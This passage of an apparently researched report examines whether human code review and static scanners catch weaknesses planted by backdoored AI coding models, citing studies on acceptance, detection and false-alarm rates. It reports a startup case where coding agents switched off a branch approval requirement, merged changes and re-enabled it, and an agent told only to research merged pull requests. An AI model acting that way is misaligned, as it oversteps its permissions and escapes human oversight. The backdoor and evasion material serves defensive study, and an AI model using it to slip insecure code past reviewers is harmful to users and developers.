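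The completion tool did less damage, mainly because of how people used it. They tended to start from an example on the web, and when they pasted in a whole block, the tool had no chance to suggest anything. Those who retyped an example already knew what they wanted to write and ignored the suggestions. But the tool could still do harm when someone was dealing with an error. One specialist had chosen a secure encryption mode and then got an unrelated error message. While he was fixing the error, the tool suggested a weak mode, and he accepted it.

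In Oh and colleagues' survey, about half of those who gave an opinion said they often or always trusted completion tools, but only 12% said so of code generators. The developers in the laboratory, who were different people, nevertheless accepted far more planted code from the code generator than from the completion tool.

### Why the specialists did no better

Code from the eight security specialists with an assistant was vulnerable in 25 of 32 cases (78%), compared with 33 of 48 cases (69%) for the 12 other developers with an assistant. None of the eight specialists used a secure encryption key.

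The specialists did somewhat better than their colleagues with the code generator (75% against 92%) and much worse with the completion tool (81% against 46%). Neither comparison is reliable because so few people took part. The non-specialists who did well with the completion tool had mostly copied good examples from the web, and the interviews showed they knew little about secure coding. Years of programming experience made no clear difference either.

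Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. Most of the specialists were unfamiliar with secure encryption practice, since not everyone in cybersecurity works with encryption. But when the researchers raised the security problems afterwards, most of the specialists already knew about them, and some had even guessed during the tasks that the study was about security. They said they had concentrated on making the program work because time was short. Jost and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as participants who reported security experience scored slightly lower than those who didn't, though that difference may be due to chance.

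Training alone is unlikely to solve the problem if specialists submit code with weaknesses they know about. Serafini and colleagues' result suggests that a reminder at the right moment might help more. One participant in Oh and colleagues' experiment got safer code from the backdoored tool by repeatedly asking for it. This worked because the backdoor did not override such requests, but another attacker's backdoor might override them.

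### How far the result carries over

The acceptance rates come from ten people per tool, so one person changes a rate by ten percentage points. If the true acceptance rate for the encryption mode were 60%, eight or more people in a group of ten would still accept it about one time in six. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that most developers in this situation accepted the planted code.

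The experiment was also artificial. Participants wrote code for researchers under time pressure, many of them in a language that wasn't their main one at work, and nobody's job or customers depended on the result. These conditions probably raised the acceptance rates. But developers also have deadlines at work, and participants in the experiment had only a few lines to check.

The backdoored model was small even for 2023 and is now very old, so the experiment provides little evidence of how convincing a current model would be. Better models could make insecure code easier or harder to notice. A current model can explain its code and answer questions about it, which might help a developer discover a problem. But when a model is nearly always right, people get less practice in finding faults and have more reason to stop looking. In Bappy and colleagues' interviews, one engineer said that AI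 tools had made him lazy and that he no longer read the code line by line. Coding agents also make faults harder to notice because they can change many files at once, while the participants in the laboratory judged one short suggestion at a time.

Oh and colleagues planted only well-known types of weakness, each with a CWE number, that a careful developer could have found in a standard security guide. Developers would probably miss a less familiar weakness even more often. Of the three examples from the checkout page, the weakened setting closely resembles what the model planted in this experiment. The added script source and the substituted dependency are different kinds of change, and none of these experiments tested whether developers notice them.

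The planted code also had to get past only one person, who had asked the assistant for code and wanted to finish the task. No scanner or second reader checked it. Oh et al. recommend manual security inspection to keep insecure code out of the finished product, but they did not test whether inspection works.

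## Would a second person reviewing the change catch it?

The developers who accepted most of the planted suggestions in Oh and colleagues' experiment had asked for the code and were trying to finish a task. A reviewer is in neither position, but can still read a malicious insertion and see nothing wrong with it, or approve the change without reading it. Experiments have measured how often people find a flaw in code they have been asked to review, and records of real pull requests give some idea of how often anyone reads the changes at all.

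### How often reviewers find a flaw in front of them

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran an online experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Each person reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java to a program for managing employees' vacations. The change contained one of two planted vulnerabilities, chosen at random. One allowed SQL injection, an attack that most programming courses cover. The other was more obscure. The program did not check the size of a number, so a user could gain something by entering a negative amount. In both versions, the visible code contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaw. Participants knew that the study was about code review, but not that it was about security.

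On the first attempt, 66 of the 146 participants (45%) found the vulnerability. The researchers then told everyone that the change contained one, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 (14% of the total) then found it, and the remaining 60 (41%) did not.

Reviewers were much more likely to find the familiar type of flaw. On the first attempt, 65% of those given the SQL injection found it, compared with 21% of those given the unchecked number, so the share was about three times as high. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found because they compare odds.

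The warning also helped more with the familiar flaw. Of the people who had missed the SQL injection, 46% found it after the warning. One participant who needed the warning explained, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". Of those who had missed the unchecked number, only 13% found it after the warning, so inattention was not the main problem there. Eight people said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same change for the vulnerability. A backdoored model's unintentional bugs could mislead a suspicious reviewer in the same way.

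If reviewers miss flaws partly because they are not thinking about security, telling them to look for security problems should help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this with 150 people and a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, the broken method that also appeared in the altered ChatGPT answers. One group simply reviewed the change, and a second was told to look for security problems. Two more groups got the same instruction and a checklist, which had either 22 general items or seven chosen to fit this change. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities.

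The table combines the two experiments, but the right-hand column means slightly different things in each. In 2021 the same people looked again after a warning, while in 2022 a separate group had the instruction from the start.

| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found with a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
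| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Password in the error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The odds of finding a vulnerability were about eight times as high in the three groups that received the instruction as in the group that did not. The checklists had no statistically significant further effect. Of the reviewers with the general list, 46% found the password in the log and 57% found the use of MD5, compared with 46% and 68% of those with the tailored list. More than half of the reviewers with a seven-item list that covered the logging flaw missed it.

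A team could give this instruction with almost no effort, but it may work less well as a standing rule than it did in a single experiment, because people get used to reminders. Some reviewers also believe that security is someone else's job. One participant who did not receive the instruction and was not very familiar with cryptography wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment".

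These detection rates could underestimate what a real team would catch, because its members know their own code and have to live with the consequences of a bad change. They could also be overestimates, because they describe volunteers who made some effort on one fairly short change, while at work people who skim also approve changes. The 2021 analysis left out people who had skipped or skimmed the first review, and the 2022 analysis left out people who neither wrote a comment nor engaged with the follow-up questions.

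In an earlier study, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) asked people to review web applications specifically for security. The applications contained SQL injection flaws, and Braz and colleagues report that the reviews were not very effective. Edmundson and colleagues also warned that manual review could be impractical because finding one vulnerability might take several reviewers. Based on the 2021 results, if each reviewer independently had a 21% chance of finding the obscure flaw, a team would need ten reviewers for a 90% chance that at least one found it. For the SQL injection, three would be enough. The true numbers are probably higher, since reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

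Review may still help security. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs, although research on Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, suggested the opposite. Only about 1% of the review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws. Reviewers evidently focus mostly on other things, as the participants in both experiments said they did.

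All of this evidence concerns the kinds of flaws that programmers introduce by accident. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would accept deliberate flaws by sending the Linux kernel's maintainers subtly flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", under false names. They withdrew their paper about the experiment in 2021, and the kernel's developers suspended contributions from the university. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches. There were too few of these patches to give a useful detection rate.

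### Whether reviewers are more careful with AI-written code

Reviewers might make up for some of these weaknesses by checking AI-written changes more carefully. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time, 19% said they would block a colleague's change until somebody resolved the doubt, while 44% said they would block an AI-written one.

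The review methods respondents reported would also help against malicious code that tests can miss. For human-written changes, 41% of respondents most often considered a change sufficiently verified when tests covered the risky behavior. For AI-written changes, only 24% did, while 55% relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases. A reviewer who reasons through those cases is more likely to notice a planted weakness than one who checks that the tests passed.

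*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that when a revision had passed the automated checks, respondents were less willing to accept it without further explanation if it came from an AI than if it came from a human. The gap was widest for refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does. For these, 146 people rated the AI-written revision lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher.

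*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to pieces of code. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label credited a person or an AI. According to a summary by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically clear effect on their decisions.

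The survey and the experiment may both be right, because they cover different situations. A revision in the experiment was a small edit that a developer could accept with one action. The survey asked about whole pull requests, where a reviewer may also wonder who understands the code and will maintain it. But both surveys asked about human-written changes first and AI-written changes second, which invites people to describe a difference. The experiment avoids this weakness. Bappy and colleagues also found that the engineers they watched described themselves in ways that were a poor guide to how they behaved.

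Two smaller experiments also give mixed results. In one, with 28 participants, people put more effort into some kinds of checking when told that a language model had written the code. In the other, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when these were labeled as machine-written, but that study predates current language models. A "written by AI" label may make some reviewers more careful, but a team should not rely on it to get a planted flaw caught. The label also stops being useful as a warning when nearly every change has it.

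Complexity is more worrying, because a malicious insertion arrives inside a larger piece of legitimate work. Some survey respondents complained that AI-written pull requests touch more files and make critical changes harder to isolate. A backdoored model's insertions would be harder to spot for the same reason, even if the model did nothing unusual to hide them.

### How many changes a person reads

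*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how reviewers inside a company read code. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached that goal about ten months later, by which time it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

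Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company used mostly AI reviewers to cover the extra work.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

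People continued to approve about half of all pull requests without commenting. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found no problems, but the approval doesn't show whether they did. The growth in AI review may make up for some of this, depending on how accurate the AI reviewers are.

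Reviewers did not neglect AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review and received about 9% more human comments. The decline is more likely due to the volume of code to review, which can reduce scrutiny of a planted flaw whether or not an AI label makes reviewers suspicious.

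Even good reviewers can't catch flaws in changes that nobody reads. As an illustration, assume an attacker's flaws were spread evenly across this company's pull requests, and its reviewers caught them at the same rate as participants in the 2021 experiment did before the warning. If people reviewed 89% of changes, they would catch about 58% of flaws as familiar as the SQL injection and 19% of flaws as obscure as the unchecked number. If they reviewed 68%, they would catch about 44% and 14%. If only the reviewers who wrote a comment had read the change, the figures would be about 14% and 4%. The loss from unreviewed changes could be smaller if the company mostly let trivial changes skip human review.

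### Why steady reverts are weak reassurance

He and colleagues looked for signs that lighter review had let more bad code through, but the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is some evidence against a sudden increase in obvious breakage, but it is very little evidence about hidden malicious code, because a team reverts a change when somebody notices that it has caused a problem. The better a malicious insertion is hidden, the less likely anyone is to revert it, so a company with undiscovered malicious code could have the same revert rate as a company with none.

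Even insertions that people found would barely affect the share of reverts. If one in a thousand of these pull requests had contained an insertion, there would have been about 196, and the share would have risen by only about a tenth of a percentage point if the company had found and reverted every one. A team that finds an old vulnerability may also fix it with a new change instead of reverting the original. He et al. caution that their measures cover a short period and miss defects and incidents, and that the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts.

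### Who reviews agents' pull requests in open source

Open-source projects keep public records of their reviews, which makes them easier to study than companies. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for fairly popular projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed another 23%, and a person had visibly taken part in only 16%.

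These figures probably make human review look rarer than it is. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without review comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read it and approved it silently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same collection and found that 22 projects accounted for half of the pull requests, and a single project for more than a quarter, so the 61% may reflect the habits of those projects more than open source in general.

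A comparison within the same projects is more informative. In these, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those written by people. But among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers of 25% of the human-written ones and only 8% of the agents'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% of the comments on human-written work. A person who gives such an instruction is recorded as taking part in the review, but may not have examined the code.

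Reviewers also change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest ones. The pull requests did not get smaller over this time. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency does not explain the rise in approvals for agents.

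Yu and colleagues think that habituation is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved and deserved more approvals, since the agents received updates during the period. This uncertainty matters less when the concern is a backdoored model. Such a model can build up a good record until its trigger appears, so even a reviewer who judges its work reasonably would have sound reasons to relax just before the one change that needed attention.

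Projects seem to be more careful when security is the stated subject. Siddiq and colleagues studied 1,293 security-related pull requests written by agents and found that maintainers merged them less often, and took longer to decide, than with agents' other pull requests. Some of this may reflect which agent wrote the change, since the gap in merge rates disappeared for two of the five agents. More importantly, the researchers identified the security-related pull requests by searching titles and descriptions for security terms and then checking the matches. A malicious insertion in a pull request titled "New checkout page" would not get this extra attention.

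### When an agent approves the change

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how a team can follow a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change, yet not know whether a person made the decision. Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit analysis software, directed many coding agents at once through a personal GitHub account. The agents wrote changes, reviewed colleagues' changes, submitted approvals and merged the results.

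From October 3, 2026, GitHub's settings required an approval from an account other than the author's before a change could enter the main version of the product. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 changes, not counting automatic dependency updates, and all of them met the requirement. But 71 of them (27%) had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary review by one person of another's work. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also showed signs that an agent had helped write it.

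This does not prove that nobody read the 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions and had an agent pass them on, and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. The remaining 192 changes were approved from the accounts of the two other engineers. One of them also used agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings before deciding. Manji points out that a reviewer who works this way checks what the agent found but may miss what the agent missed.

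This case comes from one startup, so it can't show how common the problem is. The larger studies can't measure it either, because they rely on similar records. Some of the reviews they count as human could have come from agents using people's accounts, in which case people read a smaller share of the changes than the studies report.

The shared account also gave agents more power than a reviewer should have. Before October 3, agents had repeatedly switched off the approval requirement, merged changes and switched it back on. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. As far as anyone knows, nobody at Bashi AI was using a backdoored model, but a backdoored agent with the same permissions could, in principle, approve its own insertion or suspend the approval requirement. Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts, counting only people's approvals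 toward the requirement, and preventing agents from changing the settings.

### The three changes to the checkout page

None of these studies tested an added script source, a substituted dependency or the particular weakened settings described earlier. Applying their results to the shop is therefore an inference, and it assumes that a person reads the pull request.

The weakened setting is closest to the flaws in the experiments. Code that switches off the check of a server's identity resembles the use of MD5 because each is a single visible choice that a reviewer who knows about the problem can immediately recognize as wrong. Only 21% of reviewers without a security instruction noticed MD5, compared with 61% of those with one. A detection rate in that range is a reasonable guess for the identity check, but it could easily be far off. An extra address on the list of permitted script sources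 would probably be harder to catch because it would look like the legitimate entries around it, and a reviewer would have to know which addresses belong there.

A reviewer can see the added script source too, and has more reason than usual to be careful with a checkout page. Reviewers might well question the unfamiliar address in BadSeek's version. Far fewer would probably question an address that resembled that of a payment or statistics service. The reviewer has to find out who controls the address and whether the page needs the script, which can't be settled by reading the line more closely.

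The two engineers at Bashi AI similarly told Manji that their reviews had been useful when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real data or boundary values. One said that reading the changed lines alone had added little. For the script source, the equivalent would be checking a list of approved providers or asking the colleague who manages payments.

The substituted dependency is probably the hardest of the three for a reviewer to catch. In the 2021 experiment, most reviewers missed the obscure flaw even though the visible code contained everything they needed to find it. Here they would see only a package name. A reviewer who knows the correct name may notice a wrong letter, but people often read past misspellings, and a plausible name for an unfamiliar package won't look wrong. An instruction to look up every new package might help more than the general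 instruction to look for security problems.

Careful review could even cause harm in this case. In a survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, respondents gave higher priority to running code on their own machines when an AI had written it. To run the new checkout page, a reviewer would normally have to install its packages, and installing a malicious package may be enough to cause harm. The reviewer should therefore check the package's name before running anything, or run the change on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

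## What can static analysis recognize, and how much does it miss?

Human review depends on somebody having the time and attention to read a change, whereas a team can set a static analysis scanner to apply the same rules to every pull request, including the ones nobody reads. But the scanner can only flag what its rules describe, and somebody has to write those rules in advance.

### How a scanner inspects code

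Most scanners match code against patterns, trace data through the program, or do both. Suppose the online shop's coding model writes a page where customers look up their orders, and the page contains these three lines of Python:

```
username = request.args.get("username")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + username + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line reads a username sent by the visitor's browser. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) uses the same line as an example of untrusted data. The second line inserts the username into a database command, and the third runs the command. An ordinary username brings up that customer's orders. But a visitor can instead type database code, which becomes part of the command, so the page allows SQL injection. Sending the command and the username to the database separately prevents this, because the database then never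 treats the username as an instruction.

A pattern-matching scanner breaks the code into its grammatical parts, so that spacing makes no difference, and compares those parts with its rules. One rule might describe any database command made by joining fixed text to a variable. A scanner with that rule would flag the lines above. It would also flag them if the shop's own program had set the variable's value and no visitor could change it, because the rule describes the structure of the code and not the origin of the data.

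Tracing, also called taint analysis, takes into account where data comes from. According to the documentation for Semgrep, a popular scanner that supports both methods, a tracing rule lists the sources where untrusted data enters and the sinks where it can do harm. It can also list sanitizers, steps that make the data safe.

In the example, the scanner marks the username as untrusted because it comes from a visitor, then follows it from line to line. The command on the second line contains the username, so the scanner marks the command as untrusted too. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* illustrates this with arithmetic: if y is x + 1, whoever controls x also influences y. On the third line, the command reaches the database, which is a sink, without having been made safe, so the scanner reports a vulnerability. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* gives CodeQL's rule for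 this flaw a severity of 8.8 and rates its precision as high.

Tracing avoids false alarms that a crude pattern would raise. One person asked why CodeQL had not flagged a suspicious-looking database command, and a reply on GitHub explained that the command's text is harmless unless user-controlled data enters it and the program runs it.

But tracing can also miss part of the data's path. GitHub lists several reasons, including outside libraries whose source code is unavailable and behavior that is determined only when the program runs. Following data through a whole program also takes much more computing than following it through one function. The free version of Semgrep traces data only within a single function. If the shop's code read the username in one function and ran the command in another, that version would not connect the two.

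### Why neither method recognizes intent

Both methods compare code with descriptions of known mistakes. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* that scanners usually find a flaw only if somebody has already defined its pattern. A scanner would give the same warning about the order page whether a student, a tired developer or a backdoored model had written the code.

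Harmful code that contains no mistake is a bigger difficulty. Suppose the model had added a line that sends a copy of each order to an outside server. Shops routinely send orders to outside servers, such as a delivery company's, and the harmful line could use the same instruction correctly. As with the added script source, the harm depends on who runs the server, which the code doesn't show.

The order page has a second flaw that shows the same limit. Anyone who types a customer's name can see that customer's orders, because the page never checks who is asking. Repairing the database command would not change this. To flag the flaw, a scanner would need information that the shop considers orders private, since the shop might want everyone to see other data, such as product reviews.

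A team can supply some of this knowledge by writing its own rules, which Semgrep and CodeQL both allow. For example, a rule could list the servers the shop's software may contact and flag any others. The team still decides what is acceptable, and the scanner only checks the code against that decision.

### Scanning code before and after a repair

A scanner that recognizes a vulnerability should flag the code before the repair but not after. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested this in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Infer (which analyzes how each function uses memory) on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of code from 1,116 open-source C and C++ projects, dating from 2016 to 2025. They counted a version as flagged if the scanner reported at least one problem in the files that the repair changed.

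| Scanner | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |

Semgrep and CodeQL flagged the repaired code slightly more often than the vulnerable code, so their flags did not help tell the two apart. The newer CodeQL release flagged 1,356 more vulnerable versions than the older one, but also 1,376 more repaired ones. Only the 2024 release of Infer did clearly better than chance, and it missed about 90% of the vulnerable versions.

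Crude scoring explains part of this result. Any warning in the changed files counted, even if it was unrelated to the known vulnerability, and a repaired file may still contain other real flaws. In one version of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, the 2024 release of CodeQL warned about the same piece of arithmetic before and after the repair, which dealt with an empty header and left that line unchanged. The study counted these warnings as one correct flag and one false alarm, although CodeQL had not found the known vulnerability.

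Scanners often seem to flag a vulnerable version of the code by coincidence, without detecting the vulnerability itself. Tang and colleagues inspected the cases where a scanner's score had fallen most sharply within a project. Only 6 of the 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of the 620 Infer findings in those cases touched a line that the repair had changed. These were extreme cases, so the proportions may be higher elsewhere. But the scanners probably recognized a much smaller share of the known vulnerabilities than the share of vulnerable versions they flagged.

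A scanner can also report success without having analyzed all the code. Semgrep reported success on every run, even though in 79% of the cases it logged a timeout or code it could not parse. In 109 cases, it scanned no files at all. A team that checks only whether the scan passed could wrongly conclude that unscanned code is clean.

### How much scanners miss in Python

C and C++ are difficult languages to analyze, and much AI-written code is in Python. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) examined 1,080 Python and C samples that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, each designed to test for one weakness. One trained reviewer checked every sample for its task's weakness, and a second checked a tenth of them, with very high agreement. The reviewers judged 39% of the samples vulnerable.

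CodeQL agreed with the human labels on 61% of the samples and Semgrep on 65%. A tool that called every sample secure would also have agreed with the labels 61% of the time. However, the paper's figures are not entirely consistent, and its other results imply that CodeQL's agreement was closer to 68%.

CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep found 54%. CodeQL's flags were correct 67% of the time and Semgrep's 52%. These figures imply that CodeQL raised a false alarm on roughly one secure sample in nine, and Semgrep on almost one in three. The two scanners overlapped on 30% of the vulnerable samples, so running them together would have raised the detection rate only to about 58%.

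The reviewers looked only for the weakness each task targeted, so some samples they called secure may have had other problems. The samples were also short. Whole applications are harder to analyze because untrusted data may pass through several files before it does harm.

For *RealVuln* (2026), Pellew and Raza ran scanners on 26 Python web applications that programmers had made vulnerable on purpose, for teaching or competitions. They labeled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, along with 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. One trap resembles SQL injection, but the database library automatically keeps the user's input separate from the command. To get credit, a scanner had to report an acceptable type of weakness in the right file, within ten lines of the labeled location.

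Semgrep found 17.5% of the vulnerabilities, the commercial scanner Snyk Code found 16.7%, and the free edition of SonarQube found 6.5%. The tools found only 32% of the SQL injections, even though these are textbook flaws. About four in five of Semgrep's reports matched no labeled vulnerability. SonarQube's reports were correct more often, 61% of the time, but it produced very few. Most of the language models in the same test found more vulnerabilities than these scanners did.

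Pellew and Raza sell a competing scanner, which ranked first on the measure they prefer. They disclosed this and published their labels and results. However, they ran the rival scanners with default settings, and a team that tunes its scanner might do better. They also counted a missing login check as a vulnerability even where the teaching application omitted it on purpose, which lowers the scores of tools that look for dangerous code rather than missing protections. Still, the low detection rates are not unusual, since Pellew and Raza cite another vendor's test in which the best of 36 scanners found 22.7% of the vulnerabilities in a large JavaScript application.

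### Where the false alarms come from

*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) focuses on the ten CodeQL rules that raised the most false alarms across 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known vulnerability. Those rules raised 19,456 false alarms, or about 116 per version, and found only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities they could in principle have covered. The rule for database commands made by joining text together found neither of the two vulnerabilities it could have covered.

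The ratio is worse than for CodeQL as a whole because the researchers chose the noisiest rules. They also at first counted any alert unrelated to the known vulnerability as false, so some alerts may have pointed to other real flaws. But they then examined 500 of the reported paths and locations by hand to explain why they were false.

In 37% of the 500, the program already had a safeguard that prevented the attack, such as a check on the data, but CodeQL had not recognized it. In another 29%, an attacker could not reach the code. For example, Apache Tika, a program that extracts text from documents, included an offline tool for developers that joined text into a database command the same way the shop's order page does. The text came from files the developers supplied themselves.

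Another 28% were false because CodeQL did not account for who could supply the data or see the result. In Apache Kylin, a data analysis system, CodeQL correctly reported that a web request could influence where the program copied a file. But only administrators could make that request, and the project trusted them to do so. In most of the remaining 6%, CodeQL wrongly reported that the program might not release locks that coordinate simultaneous tasks.

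In the Kylin example, CodeQL traced the data accurately but could not judge whether the person supplying it was trustworthy. Recognizing malicious code poses a similar problem in reverse, because the code may look ordinary while the person who benefits from it is untrustworthy.

Sajadi and colleagues also rewrote the rules to make exceptions for the harmless situations they had found. The new rules removed 82% of the false alarms they had studied, but only 16% of the alarms in the larger collection, because many exceptions depended on details of one project. They also removed seven of the 56 correct reports. Tuning a scanner can save a team a lot of work, but each exception may hide a real flaw.

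### Why the results differ so much

Semgrep's detection rate was 54% on short samples and 17.5% on whole Python applications. Other scanners' results also varied between tests. Gnieciak and Szandala tested three scanners on ten small C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities and gave each an F1 score, which is high only if a scanner finds most vulnerabilities and raises few false alarms. Snyk Code scored 0.55 out of 1, CodeQL 0.39 and SonarQube 0.26. In Pellew and Raza's test, Snyk Code scored 0.21 and SonarQube 0.12.

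The programming language is one reason, since a scanner needs separate rules and a separate way of reading the code for each language. Size is another reason, because Gnieciak and Szandala's projects had at most ten files and about 5,000 characters of code each, so a scanner only had to follow data over short paths. The types of flaws also differed. Gnieciak and Szandala's projects contained passwords written into the code and outdated encryption, which a scanner can often recognize from a single line, while many of the flaws in Pellew and Raza's applications depend on what the whole program does.

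Results also depend on which rules are switched on. The rules that Tang and colleagues ran with the 2021 release of CodeQL did not include one for using memory after the program has freed it, a well-known and dangerous weakness, but the 2024 release did. For Semgrep, they used 170 rules but counted only the 61 that produce at least a warning, leaving out the purely informational ones. A single general rule accounted for 63% of the resulting findings, so adding or removing one rule could have changed the results considerably.

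A team therefore can't take its scanner's detection rate from a published benchmark. It could get a better estimate by scanning old versions of its own software that contained known vulnerabilities, then the repaired versions. Someone would need to check whether each warning concerned the vulnerability or something else nearby.

### Scanning code that somebody has poisoned

The flaws in these benchmarks were accidents or exercises. Only a few studies have tested scanners on deliberately planted weaknesses.

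Attackers can poison a coding model through its training data, so a company might scan the examples before training on them. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep for this on 1,200 short Python examples. Semgrep flagged 91 examples even when all 1,200 were clean.

When 60 of the examples were poisoned, Semgrep caught 35 (58%) but also flagged 80 clean ones (7%), so only 30% of its flags were correct. When 240 were poisoned, it caught 149 (62%) and flagged 38 clean ones, so 80% of its flags were correct. Its detection rate hardly changed, but there were many more poisoned examples to find. The first result is closer to a realistic attack, because attacks can succeed with less than 3% of the data poisoned, as Improta notes.

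Semgrep missed about 40% of the flaws planted in the training examples, even though they were of well-known types and nobody had tried to hide them from a scanner. It still did better than two methods that looked for statistical irregularities inside the trained models. The result has some bearing on finished software, because a model trained on the poisoned examples would learn to write similar code.

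In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, on vulnerable Python code written by a backdoored model. CodeShield caught about 74% of the code with a weakness that lets an attacker run system commands. It caught none of the code with the other three types of weakness they report: poor input checking, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

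Gaps in CodeShield's rules are a more likely explanation for this result than stealth. Tran and colleagues present it as evidence that the attack is stealthy, but CodeShield performed almost identically on vulnerable code that the model wrote without the trigger, catching none of the same three types and about 74% of the fourth. The researchers had used CodeQL to decide which programs were vulnerable, so CodeQL had flagged every program that CodeShield missed. A team with a different scanner might have caught all of them. For the same reason, the study can't show how many planted weaknesses CodeQL would miss.

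In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that scanners flagged plain planted weaknesses but missed disguised ones. Detection rates from ordinary benchmarks are therefore estimates for attackers who don't try to evade scanners, and are probably too high for those who do.

### What scanning does well

A scanner has some advantages over a person in finding plain versions of known weaknesses, including that it applies a rule every time. Most of the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment overlooked the use of MD5 when nobody had mentioned security. A scanner with a rule against MD5 will flag it in every file it can read, regardless of the change's length or the author's record.

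A scanner's findings also don't depend on how the code was produced. As a small example, CodeShield's result on system commands was steady with and without the trigger. The findings also don't depend on whether the requested feature works, which was enough to satisfy most of the developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment. A scanner with suitable rules might have flagged many of the planted suggestions those developers accepted, although nobody ran one.

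Semgrep scans source files without building the program first. Scanning is also cheap. Gnieciak and Szandala listed 2025 prices from nothing for the basic edition of SonarQube to $25 a month per developer for Snyk Code. Most of the expense is the time people spend on the warnings, which depends on how many rules the team switches on.

Of the three changes to the shop's checkout page, the weakened setting is the one a scanner is best suited to catch. Turning off the check of a server's identity usually takes one recognizable instruction, and finished software rarely has a good reason to do it, so a rule against it should raise few false alarms. At a company like the one He and colleagues studied, a scanner could apply that rule even to the many pull requests that no person reviewed.

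## Would anything flag an added script source?

The added script source is harder for a scanner to catch. Suppose the coding model adds this line to the shop's checkout page:

```
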